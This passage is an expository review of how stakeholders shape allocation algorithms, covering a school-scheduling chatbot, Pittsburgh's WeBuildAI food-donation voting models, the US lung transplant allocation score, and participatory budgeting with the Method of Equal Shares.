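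The gap between vague and precise speakers also depended on the chatbot's design. With a general chatbot that had no briefing on the problem, vague speakers succeeded in 31.2 percent of conversations and precise speakers in 31.6 percent. The fixed tools helped both groups but widened the gap to 16.5 percentage points, probably because they suit the way precise speakers talk. The simulated preferences contain cut-offs, and a precise speaker can state the number to enter in the tool that sets them. In one example, a coordinator mentions a limit of 2,050 students, and the chatbot immediately uses it to find the best schedule.

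A software improvement can therefore help everyone and still give articulate people a larger advantage. These figures come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so the gap could differ with newer models. Real people who speak vaguely may also differ from the simulated ones, who always have exact preferences behind their vague words.

### One speaker at a time

Each conversation is meant to find the best schedule for one speaker, but a district can adopt only one schedule. In the Ortega parent's best schedule, Everett Middle School starts at 7:50, while the principal in the other example wants it to start at 9:30.

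No schedule gives both what they want. Moving Everett's start from 8:00 to 9:30, a 90-minute change, adds 9 minutes to the average change across the 10 schools. The other nine schools add at least 7.5 minutes, because six of them currently start at times that are no longer available. The average change is at least 16.5 minutes, which exceeds the Ortega parent's limit of 11.5. Better conversations would make this conflict clearer, but someone would still have to decide it.

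Drossman and colleagues leave interaction between stakeholders to future work. If a district used their chatbot with hundreds of parents, it would have hundreds of requests and no rule for combining them. The district could give the transcripts to a language model and ask for a fair compromise, but the rule would then depend on that model's unstable defaults. If each new speaker continued from the last speaker's schedule, the process would favour whoever came last, since the tools allow anyone to fix the start time of any school.

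Some interests are missing even if every speaker's wishes count equally. In the Ortega parent's best schedule, Balboa High School starts at 7:50, 40 minutes earlier than California law allows. The chatbot accepts this because the simplified problem leaves out the state's limits, and none of the 109 sets of preferences includes teenagers' sleep as a goal. A speaker linked to a high school may want a later start there, but the speaker in this conversation has a child in pre-kindergarten. A district could protect Balboa's students by adding the legal limits as constraints before anyone uses the chatbot.

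## Food deliveries in Pittsburgh: stakeholders build models that vote for them

The San Francisco chatbot could help one parent at a time find a timetable, but it had no rule for combining the wishes of hundreds of parents. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a design with such a rule. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a small model of their own judgement. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

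412 Food Rescue is not a public body, but its staff, like those of many public bodies, were unsure how to balance efficiency with fairness. Dispatchers chose a recipient organisation for each donation, sometimes handling 100 or more in a day, and often picked the most convenient one. As a result, 20 percent of the organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Always choosing the nearest organisation would save volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food would tend to stay there. Favouring the poorest areas could mean longer drives and more work finding drivers.

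### A model of each participant

Lee and colleagues recruited people through an email to the organisation's contacts and paid them $10 an hour. There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six came from donors.

The researchers had already interviewed stakeholders about what makes a donation fair. From the answers they kept eight factors that people mentioned often and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the recipient's number of clients, the type of food, the weeks since its last donation, its recent total, and the poverty, income and access to food in its clients' neighbourhood. Building a model then took three sessions:

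1. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which one should get the donation.
2. Participants wrote a scoring rule, for example by giving more points for a higher poverty rate. Afterwards, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 pairs.
3. Each participant compared the scoring rule with a model that a program had fitted to the paired choices, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their views.

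The fitted model is a weighted sum. In an invented example, a volunteer's model gives travel time a weight of −4 and poverty a weight of 3, with both scaled so that 1 means 60 minutes or 60 percent. A pantry 12 minutes away in an area with 18 percent poverty scores −4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. A shelter 30 minutes away in an area with 48 percent poverty scores −4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it ranks higher.

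People do not always answer such questions consistently, so the model adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each score. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the volunteer would choose the shelter only 58 percent of the time. The program looks for the weights that best explain a participant's choices.

Fourteen participants answered 50 new pairs as a test. On average, the fitted models predicted 83 percent of the answers and the handwritten rules 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing at random. The fitted models ranged from 56 to 94 percent, so they represented some people much better than others. The volunteer whose model scored 56 percent had written a rule that predicted 80 percent of their answers.

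Ten of the 15 people who reached the third session preferred the fitted model, and five preferred their own rule. One of the five, the director of a shelter and food pantry, chose his rule, which was right 76 percent of the time, over a model that was right 90 percent of the time. He thought policy should come from principles rather than a series of individual cases.

How people were asked also changed some of their answers. One staff member wrote a scoring rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but she gave more weight to travel time in her paired choices because they reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model fitted to those choices. Either version could plausibly be her considered view, so whoever designs the questions has some control over the weights, as does whoever writes the prompt when a language model translates a request.

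### Combining the rankings with the Borda rule

The Borda rule gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With *m* options, the one in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points, and the highest total wins. Suppose five models rank three recipients:

| Models | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |
| Two models | Pantry | Youth club | Shelter |

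The shelter gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, the pantry 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and the youth club 2 × 1 = 2. The pantry wins because no model ranks it last, even though three of the five models rank the shelter first.

Now suppose the youth club is closed that afternoon. With two options left, first place is worth 1 point, so the shelter wins 3 to 2. The closure changes who gets the food, even though the youth club would not have received it anyway. Borda meets Arrow's other conditions but violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This could matter in Pittsburgh, where the options change with each donation because some organisations are closed or cannot take that type of food.

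Lee and colleagues chose the rule because it is fairly simple and works well with imperfect models of people's preferences. It also avoids comparing one person's scores with another's, since it uses only the order in which each model ranks the recipients. The drawback is that a recipient gets the same one-point lead over the next whether the model scores it much higher or only slightly higher.

### Who got how many votes

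All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues asked them to divide the voting power among the groups, averaged the answers, and split each group's share equally among its models. The last two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 | Share if every model had one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
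| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 13% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 26% |

A staff member had about five times as many votes as someone from a recipient organisation. Participants gave staff the most votes because they run the service and know every part of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the fewest votes or tied them for the fewest, because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

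Participants set the voting shares, which is unusual and makes the staff's large share easier to defend. The shares affect policy because staff models give travel time and the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the other groups' models weight everything fairly evenly except the recipient's size. Lee and colleagues did not report whether a different division of votes would have changed where the food went.

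The people who eat the food had no vote. 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about deliveries to consider the effects on everyone involved, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. The participants were also unrepresentative in race and education, as all but one were white and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

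Lee and colleagues argue that participants could gain little from giving false answers, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is less convincing for recipient organisations. A pantry's size and its neighbourhood's poverty rate change little between donations, so a large pantry whose model favours large organisations would benefit repeatedly, although with 3 votes in 100 it could not do much alone.

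### Where the food would have gone

Lee and colleagues tested the combined system on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' own.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
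| Median poverty rate in clients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in clients' area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voting models spread donations much more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent somewhat more to poorer areas, with slightly shorter trips. The dispatchers' choices had apparently left a lot of room to improve both equity and efficiency at once on these measures.

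Spreading deliveries more evenly is not hard, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. It is more impressive that the system did so while favouring poorer areas and shortening trips. The simulation checked only whether an organisation was open and handled that type of food, but a real organisation might also have refused a delivery because its fridge was full. In the full design, a dispatcher would choose from the system's top 12 suggestions, which could bring back some of the old habits.

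The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from voting, because Lee and colleagues compared the system only with dispatchers and random choice. A single formula with sensible weights might have done about as well, since all the participants wanted to favour poorer areas and considered distance.

### Trust among the people who took part

All participants said that the organisation's openness and its inclusion of several groups increased their trust and made the system seem fairer. Eight became more sympathetic to 412 Food Rescue, some because they had found the choices hard themselves. Most also liked having a dispatcher make the final decision.

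After seeing one another's models, eight people were reassured that others shared their basic principles. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it.

These results are encouraging for legitimacy, but they come from people who volunteered, stayed with the project and gave their opinions to the researchers who ran it. The models had not yet been used to allocate any food. A harder test would be to ask the organisation that received 59 donations whether it would accept 20 or fewer, especially if it had not taken part.

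### Choosing between pairs or writing sentences

Choosing between two options takes no skill with words. The program records the same choice whether a participant gives ten reasons for choosing the shelter or none. Repeating a wish doesn't add a vote, as it does in systems that count each clause as one. The US transplant network has also used paired comparisons to ask the public how to weight the criteria for allocating lungs.

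Lee and colleagues did not compare fluent and less fluent participants, so the gain in equality is inferred from the design. It also applies only to people who can spare several hours. Eight of the 23 participants, including four of the six donors, left before the session in which they would have checked their models. The simulation still counted votes from all 23 models, including the eight that their owners had never approved.

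Participants choose between two lists of the same factors, so they cannot raise a new one, such as a broken fridge or a pantry's evening hours. One staff member remarked that a computer would never know that someone at a certain place loves peaches and makes peach pies. The fitted models also miss some preferences that the choices do reveal. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, but a weighted sum can only favour larger organisations or smaller ones. A more flexible version captured this preference but was slightly less accurate overall, probably because there were too few answers to fit it.

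412 Food Rescue now also uses free text, for a different purpose. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that has sorted volunteers' comments there since May 2025. The model labels seven kinds of problem, such as wrong directions or too little food, suggests corrections to the directions, and helps rank donors and recipients for follow-up. The comments include details that no set of paired choices would have revealed, such as one volunteer's account of waiting half an hour for three boxes of apples and then getting a cart of leftover Easter candy.

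Volunteers left only 14,439 comments on more than 200,000 trips, or about 7 percent at most. The follow-up ranking uses the share of trips with a reported problem or a rating below the maximum, so a long complaint counts no more than a short one. But a volunteer who leaves neither a comment nor a low rating still has no influence.

In the earlier project, staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. When the models showed that many did not, one staff member wondered whether the organisation had mainly been hearing "from the people who care". Complaints may have given staff this impression, and asking everyone the same questions corrected it.

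The two methods can work together if people first say in their own words what matters and then weigh the resulting factors in pairs. Lee and colleagues did roughly this, but they chose which factors from the interviews to keep.

### What the organisation adopted

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system and to include clients of the recipient organisations in the next version. No published work shows that the voting models have chosen recipients for real donations.

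A simpler tool did go into use. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024) introduces Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the dispatch software that 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations use. It traces the feature to research with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn. The software removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves others up the list if they are close to the donor or have not received a donation recently. A dispatcher then chooses which organisation receives the food.

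Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors that staff models weighted most in 2019. Poverty, income and access to food, which the other groups weighted about as heavily, are not in the ranking. The stated reason is that Food Rescue Hero wanted to use figures on food insecurity, but its partners' areas do not all measure it consistently. The ranking is still closer to the staff's priorities than to the other groups'. The voting models would also have been hard to extend to other cities, where 23 people from Pittsburgh have no particular claim to decide.

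The new tool may well have spread food more evenly. Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports in *People Over Algorithms* (2025) that deliveries to the quarter of sites with the fewest have doubled since the launch. Ridge gives no comparison group, and some of those sites may have just joined or had a slow period, in which case their deliveries would probably have risen anyway.

Alexandros Psomas, one of Lee's co-authors, later helped build a similar platform for another food network, and it went live in April 2024. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) uses theory and experiments to choose the platform's algorithm. The platform was also meant to make a skewed distribution fairer, so designers can pursue that goal without stakeholder voting.

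### Consultation and "participation-washing"

Few projects have gone as far as the one in Pittsburgh. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, followed their 2021 study with an analysis of 80 papers and 12 interviews with researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on narrow questions, often about the user interface:

- Only 8 of the 80 projects let stakeholders influence the model, its features, its objective function or its decision thresholds.
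- Project leaders chose the stakeholders in 74.
- Of the 68 that asked about preferences or values, 57 did so only once.
- None let stakeholders reject the use of AI.

WeBuildAI did better than most on the first and third counts, because participants set the weights over several sessions. But Delgado and colleagues use it as an example of an algorithmic proxy, a model that stands in for a person. They object that such a model captures someone's values at only one moment, and that people who rank options chosen by experts have no way to propose others. One interviewee who had worked on resource allocation found that many participants' priorities changed during the process.

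The same interviewee defended the method because people cannot vote 100 times a day and staff may have only a minute or so for each decision. This is a good argument for using models in daily operation, but it is not a reason to stop people from revising their models later. Lee and colleagues planned to explore allowing such revisions.

A harsher criticism is that participation can be just for show, which Mona Sloane and colleagues called "participation washing" in 2022. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) summarises the charge that participatory methods can benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions that were not made democratically.

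Some practitioners reply that a little participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often means two hours of someone's time, but that getting 80 percent closer to a goal is still a win. Delgado and colleagues answer that limited participation can be worse than none if it exploits people, strengthens existing inequalities or replaces more meaningful involvement. They recommend that each project state how much authority participants will have, because giving them full control is not always the right goal.

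By that standard, the charge does not fit the 2019 design well, because participants could see how their models affected the ranking, and they decided how to divide the votes. The charge fits better if an organisation uses such a project to justify a later tool whose criteria the participants did not choose. Food Rescue Hero credits the research but does not present its ranking as the stakeholders' decision.

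Tools often fall out of use after the researchers leave. Kim and colleagues reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers. Three said that algorithms they had built for non-profits were no longer used after the handover, in some cases because the non-profit had changed how it collected data. Money for maintenance was hard to find. Community partners sometimes gained other benefits, such as funding or better record-keeping, but their members no longer had any say through the algorithm. Before recruiting participants, a public agency could reduce this risk by deciding who will maintain the models, how participants can update them, and who must explain a decision to drop them.

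## Lung transplants in the United States: setting the weights in public

Since 9 March 2023, the United States has ranked patients waiting for lungs using a formula with weights based partly on paired comparisons. The Pittsburgh models, by contrast, ranked recipients only in a simulation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which operates under a 1984 federal law, writes the ranking rules for donated organs. Anyone can look up the formula's weights and calculate a patient's score by hand.

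### How a patient's points add up

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the compatible patients by their composite allocation score, which runs from 0 to 100. The first offer goes to the patient at the top. If that patient's hospital declines, the offer moves down the list.

The old system sorted patients into 36 ordered groups before comparing how sick they were. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a much healthier one at 249 (Miller and Alcorn, 2021, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). The new score has no such boundaries. For each attribute, a rating scale turns the patient's details into a percentage, and the weight is the number of points that 100 percent earns.

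The table shows the weights and the points for one of the invented patients in the scoring guide from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of the federal health department that oversees the network. The patient is 69 and once donated an organ. The points are based on the current weights and are rounded.

| Attribute | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 | Patient | Points |
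|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 | 200 of 365 | 3.23 |
| Survival: expected days alive in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 | 1,270 of 1,826 | 16.42 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | B | 2.11 |
| Share of donors ruled out by antibodies | 5 | 4.72 | 51% | 0.45 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 | 195 cm | 0.86 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 | No | 0 |
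| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 | Yes | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 | 260 nautical miles | 12.89 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 40.69 |

The urgency rating for a patient with *d* expected days is (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24. For 200 days this gives 13.7 percent, or 3.23 points out of 23.61. The curve is steep at the urgent end, so a patient with 10 expected days gets 21.5 points. The survival rating is linear.

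Urgency and survival have equal weights, but they do not affect every patient's score equally. A weight is the maximum number of points a patient can get, and the rating scale determines how many most patients receive. The median adult on the list in 2023 and early 2024 had an expected survival of 328 days without a transplant, which is worth only 0.4 points for urgency. Urgency therefore moves a few very sick patients to the top and barely separates the rest.

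### Two patients and one changed weight

In May 2026 the network raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and reduced the other weights proportionally. It also replaced the two rating scales for distance with a new one. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both sets of formulas, so it is possible to change one part at a time.

Suppose Ruth and Carl differ in only two ways. Ruth has 200 expected days of life without a transplant, and her hospital is 900 nautical miles from the donor. Carl has 290 expected days, and his hospital is 100 nautical miles away.

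| Weight on distance | Distance scale | Ruth's lead on urgency | Carl's lead on distance | Who gets the offer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Old | 2.45 | 1.39 | Ruth, by 1.1 |
| 15 | Old | 2.31 | 2.09 | Ruth, by 0.2 |
| 10 | New | 2.45 | 5.30 | Carl, by 2.9 |
| 15 | New | 2.31 | 7.95 | Carl, by 5.6 |

Changing the scale alone flips the order, because a hospital 900 miles away gets 35 percent of the distance points on the new scale, down from about 74 percent on the old ones. If the old scales were kept, the weight would have to pass about 16.3 to flip the order, and the new weight does not. Public objections to the change mostly concern the five points that moved to distance, but people who debate only the weights can miss the part of a formula that matters more.

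### Comparing goals in pairs

To choose the original weights, the network's lung committee first worked out the weights implicit in the old system. Distance had accounted for about 81 percent of a patient's priority, and urgency and survival together for 10 percent.

The committee then used the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, to ask people what the weights should be. Participants compare goals two at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other. The lung exercise had six goals, which made 15 pairs.

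Someone might say that urgency is twice as important as being a child and six times as important as distance, and that being a child is three times as important as distance. These answers fit the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, so the weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the last answer is "five times" instead, the answers conflict, because 2 × 5 is 10, not 6. To reach a compromise, the method multiplies each goal's ratios and takes the cube root, because there are three goals. This gives 2.29 for urgency, 1.36 for being a child and 0.32 for distance. Dividing each number by their sum gives weights of 58, 34 and 8 percent.

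This takes less time than choosing between dozens of particular recipients, as people did in Pittsburgh, but the questions are more abstract. It is hard to say how important distance is without knowing whether the choice is between 50 and 100 miles or between 50 and 5,000.

In 2020, 196 people completed the exercise. OPTN (2020) gives their backgrounds:

- transplant hospital professionals, 44 percent
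- patients, a group that includes relatives and donors, 31 percent
- staff of the organisations that recover organs, 9 percent
- other medical, transplant or research professionals, 7 percent
- general public and others, 5 percent
- laboratory professionals who match donors and patients, 4 percent

Professionals therefore made up nearly two thirds of the participants. About ten participants came from the general public, which supplies the organs. Only about ten people in the patient group were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many patients came from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. When asked about this, network staff said that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample.

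A different mix of people might not have changed the main results much, because most groups put children and survival near the top and distance near the bottom. The exception was the staff who recover organs. They gave more weight to distance, which affects their own work, and put former organ donors first.

### From the exercise to the final weights

The table compares the exercise with the weights the network adopted, in percent.

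| | Old system | Exercise | Adopted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency and survival together | 10 | about 50 | 50 |
| Age (priority for children) | 4 | 20 to 22 | 20 |
| Former organ donors | not estimated | about 12 | 5 |
| Distance | 81 | 10 | 10 |

The adopted weights followed the exercise closely, except for the weight given to former donors. The committee reasoned that former donors very rarely need lungs and that a higher weight would take points from other goals. Miller and Alcorn also report that respondents gave about 40 percent to blood type, antibodies and height. That figure cannot be right, because the others already add up to about 92 percent.

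The balance between urgency and survival is better evidence that the exercise influenced the outcome than the matching numbers on distance and children, where the committee's own answers were similar. Committee members first split their weight between urgency and survival about 75 to 25, while several outside groups split it about equally. Staff asked members to read the participants' comments and explain the merits of views they did not hold. OPTN (2020) records a discussion of these differences two days before the members repeated the exercise. The final split between urgency and survival was equal.

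Simulations also supported the equal split. The table shows three of the scenarios the committee examined. The two new scenarios put a weight of 10 on distance.

| | Old system | Equal weights | Urgency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 |
| Recipients who die within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.7% |
| Median distance, nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 345 |

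Doubling the weight on urgency would have prevented more deaths on the waiting list, but the committee found that equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. Researchers at MIT, including Dimitris Bertsimas of the Boston school plan, mapped other trade-offs. They found, for example, that increasing the priority weight for children beyond 20 made little difference to how many children got a transplant.

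Participants' written comments also changed how the committee measured survival after a transplant. The network had been measuring it over one year, and the exercise asked about it in those terms. Some participants wrote that one year was too short, and the committee changed it to five. In the simulations, the longer measure reduced transplant rates for patients over 65, who are less likely to live that long. The comments thus helped move lungs from older patients to younger ones, an effect that a list of weights would not show.

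The full proposal was open for public comment in August and September 2021 and drew 237 comments, the most of any proposal in that round. Fewer than 1 percent of respondents opposed it. Some asked for more weight on former donors or less on survival, and the committee explained its reasoning but changed none of the weights. Among the items it had specifically asked the public about, it changed only the number of decimal places. People who wanted to influence the weights needed to have taken part in the pairwise exercise a year earlier.

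### Lawsuits over distance

A lawsuit had already changed lung distribution much faster. Until November 2017, the network offered lungs first within the donor's local service area, so a healthier patient inside the area could receive a lung before a sicker one just outside it. That month Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old patient in New York, sued the federal health department. A court ordered the department to review the rule urgently, and within a week of the filing the network had replaced the service areas with a circle extending 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital.

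Liver patients in New York, California and Massachusetts brought a similar case in July 2018 to gain more access to livers. In December the network's board approved wider sharing of livers and chose continuous scores as the future framework for all organs. Hospitals and patients, mostly in the South and Midwest, then sued to block the new rules and keep their access. The rules took effect in May 2019, but a judge suspended them within days, and they did not return until February 2020.

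These patients could rely on a federal regulation that forbids the network to base allocation on where a patient lives or is listed, except as far as medical and practical aims require. The regulation does not set how many points a former donor should get, so a court would have little basis for changing the number from 5 to 12. A lawsuit also requires a lawyer willing to act quickly, and few people on a waiting list have one.

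Speed also has a drawback. In a comment in May 2026, eight and a half years after the change, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution of the network, argued that the old service areas had discouraged hospitals from listing extremely sick patients because few local donors were available. A court considering one patient's emergency is poorly placed to examine such effects.

A hospital can also ask the Lung Review Board for extra points if it believes the formula misjudges a patient. Nine transplant specialists vote on the written request. Hospitals appealed 60 refusals between 2005 and 2021 and won 24 of those appeals. These requests are the closest the system comes to being steered through natural language, and a patient needs a doctor who will write one. None of these routes adds points for people whose doctors never refer them to the waiting list.

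### The blood type error

Patients with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, while everyone else can receive type O lungs too. The score was supposed to compensate for this, and the simulations had predicted that type O patients would do better.

In the first three months, transplants to type O patients fell from 308 to 276, although transplants overall rose by 15.9 percent, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the simulation had mistakenly let type O patients receive lungs from donors of every blood type.

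The published weight for blood type was 5, but the rating scale gave patients at most 0.455 points, the amount for type O, which was less than a tenth of that weight. People had debated whether 5 was the right number without noticing that the scale nearly eliminated its effect. On 27 September 2023, the network raised the type O points to 5, after what OPTN (2023) describes as a special two-week comment period and rapid board approval.

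Lyden and colleagues found that the transplant rate for type O patients then rose by 29 percent. They also estimated that if the corrected points had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 49 fewer. Access would have been fairer, but total deaths on the list would have stayed at about 105, with roughly four or five fewer among type O patients and four more among type A.

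The network told Medical Xpress (2024) that its routine monitoring had found the problem, though concerns from the transplant community also played a part. No patient had to sue or fill in a pairwise exercise to start this correction. Monitoring can help people who never speak up, but only if someone has chosen to count their group.

### Who can overrule the score

The lung score comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than any earlier case. The network's board must explain its rules to the health department, whose regulation requires the board to review them periodically. Courts can review whether the rules are lawful. The network publishes monitoring results, and its staff check every list that led to a transplant to see whether the organ went to patients in the right order. Rule changes normally start in a specialist committee and go through public comment before the board votes.

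In October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in the number of lungs that went to patients out of order. One likely reason is that the new score brings more distant hospitals to the top of each list. OPTN (2023) reports that the median number of transplant programs that received an offer before one accepted had risen from 4 to 10. Every refusal takes time, and lungs do not keep for long. On 20 November the board used an emergency procedure to change the distance score in favour of nearby hospitals. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, with public comment to follow, and lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

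Patients and doctors objected in comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Several said the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. One patient cited a protest letter in which 17 patient groups warned that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that out-of-order transplants had already fallen back to their earlier level under closer scrutiny. Two doctors from Tampa General Hospital feared that older patients with scarred lungs, who already get fewer survival points, would lose offers of lungs from distant donors.

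The board had a real problem to solve, since a fair ranking does little good if organs are not allocated according to it. Its case for skipping prior comment is much weaker. More than five months passed between the vote and the change, and the blood type correction had shown that two weeks could be enough for comments. Because the score adds up to 100, raising one weight lowers the others by default. The change therefore reduced the points for blood type O from 5 to 4.72, although nobody had decided that type O patients needed less help.

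HRSA is also working with a contractor on the governing body. American Institutes for Research's *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System* lists eroding public trust among the concerns behind this work.

### Results since 2023, and the other organs

Removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 52 in a similar period before the change to 30 in the first three months after it. This 42 percent drop was close to the 40 percent fall in deaths that the simulations had predicted. Over a longer period, MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* reports that mortality on the waiting list fell from 11.2 to 4.1 percent, which is a drop of 63 percent, not the 75 percent in the title. Among the most urgent 5 percent of patients, it fell from 34.5 to 6.5 percent. These figures use the system before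 2017 as the baseline, so they include the effects of the lawsuit and any improvements in care.

The median distance donor lungs travel rose from 193 nautical miles to 344 in the first three months, and OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports a median of 417 after the blood type correction. The 2026 change should shorten the distance but may leave the sickest patients somewhat worse off. The network plans to compare deaths, distance and out-of-order transplants before and after May 2026, with breakdowns by blood type and urgency.

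Lungs were meant to be the first of several organs to get a continuous score. The network ran a similar pairwise exercise for kidneys in early 2022, with 431 participants, more than twice as many as for lungs (OPTN, 2022). When the board voted in November 2025 to raise the weight on distance, its resolution covered every organ policy with such points but changed the text of only the lung policy. More than three years after the kidney exercise, the weights from it were still not being used to decide who got a kidney.

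## Participatory budgeting: votes, project texts and proportional rules

The 196 people who compared goals for the lung score advised a committee, which could still change the weights. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on specific projects, and a rule announced in advance determines from the votes which ones the city will fund.

Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. It reached Poland in 2011, starting in Sopot, and a 2018 change in the law made it compulsory in cities with county status (Radzioch and Scheffs, *Różnice w realizacji budżetów obywatelskich w Polsce*, 2024). By the end of 2022, 320 Polish municipalities were using it, according to the University of Warsaw. Poznań, for example, set aside 28 million zł for its 2025 edition, including 20.4 million for district projects, according to the City of Poznań's *Zalacznik nr 3 Wyciag z raportu ewaluacji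 Poznanskiego Budzetu Obywatelskiego 2026* (2026).

In early versions, city councils chose the projects after discussing them with citizens' representatives, as *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) explains. Today the process usually has four steps:

1. Residents propose projects, and experts estimate what each would cost.
2. Officials or a committee remove proposals that are infeasible or duplicate others.
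3. Residents vote on the rest. Wrocław let each voter choose up to 2 projects, Toulouse 3 and Warsaw 10.
4. A rule picks winners that fit the budget.

Most cities use what researchers call the greedy rule. It funds projects from most votes to fewest and skips any that cost more than the money left.

### How a minority's project can win

Suppose a town has €100,000 and 100 voters, 60 in the north and 40 in the south. Everyone votes only for projects in their own half of town.

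| Project | Cost | Votes | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park (north) | €48,000 | 60 | Funded | Funded |
| Cycle path (north) | €22,000 | 50 | Funded | Funded |
| Street lights (north) | €30,000 | 45 | Funded | Not funded |
| Library (south) | €24,000 | 40 | Not funded | Funded |

Under the usual rule, all the money goes to the north, although 40 percent of the voters live in the south. Something similar happened in Warsaw in 2021. According to the University of Warsaw, 39 percent of voters directed 46 percent of the money to cycling projects. Another 4.5 percent voted for a school running track that would have cost 3.2 percent of the budget, but it was not funded.

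The Method of Equal Shares, developed by the Warsaw mathematician Piotr Skowron and others, gives each voter an equal, imaginary share of the budget. A project can win only if its supporters can pay for it with what is left of their shares. Among the projects that pass this test, the one with the most votes comes first. If some supporters have too little left for an equal part of the cost, the others pay more, and the project is ranked as if it had fewer votes.

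In the example, each voter starts with €1,000. The park's 60 supporters pay €800 each and have €200 left. The 50 people who want the cycle path now have only €10,000 between them, and the 45 who want street lights have €9,000, so neither project can win yet. The library's 40 supporters pay €600 each.

That leaves €28,000 unspent, so the program raises each voter's share by one unit of currency and starts again. It repeats this until no other project fits the real budget or the total would exceed it. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes this variant. When each share reaches €1,240, the cycle path's supporters each have €440 left after paying for the park, which is exactly enough to fund the path. The three projects cost €94,000, and the remaining €6,000 cannot pay for street lights.

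The method has a proportionality guarantee called extended justified representation. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) defines it using groups of voters that agree on a set of projects and are large enough to afford it. A group of *k* of the *n* voters can afford a set costing up to *b* × *k*/*n*, where *b* is the budget. In every such group, at least one member must be as satisfied with the outcome as they would be with that set alone. The southern voters can afford €100,000 × 40/100 = €40,000, so they are entitled to the library. The usual rule breaks the guarantee because it gives none of them anything.

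Equal Shares meets the guarantee in full when satisfaction is the number of a voter's chosen projects that win. The version in the example measures satisfaction by the money spent on those projects and meets a slightly weaker form, which allows a shortfall of less than one project. The guarantee covers "at least one member" of each such group, and for some sets of ballots no outcome can satisfy every member of every group.

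Equal Shares tracks whose money has already been spent, so a majority cannot use the same 60 votes to win every project. Unlike the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules, it does not maximize an overall score.

### Wieliczka, Aarau and the cities that followed

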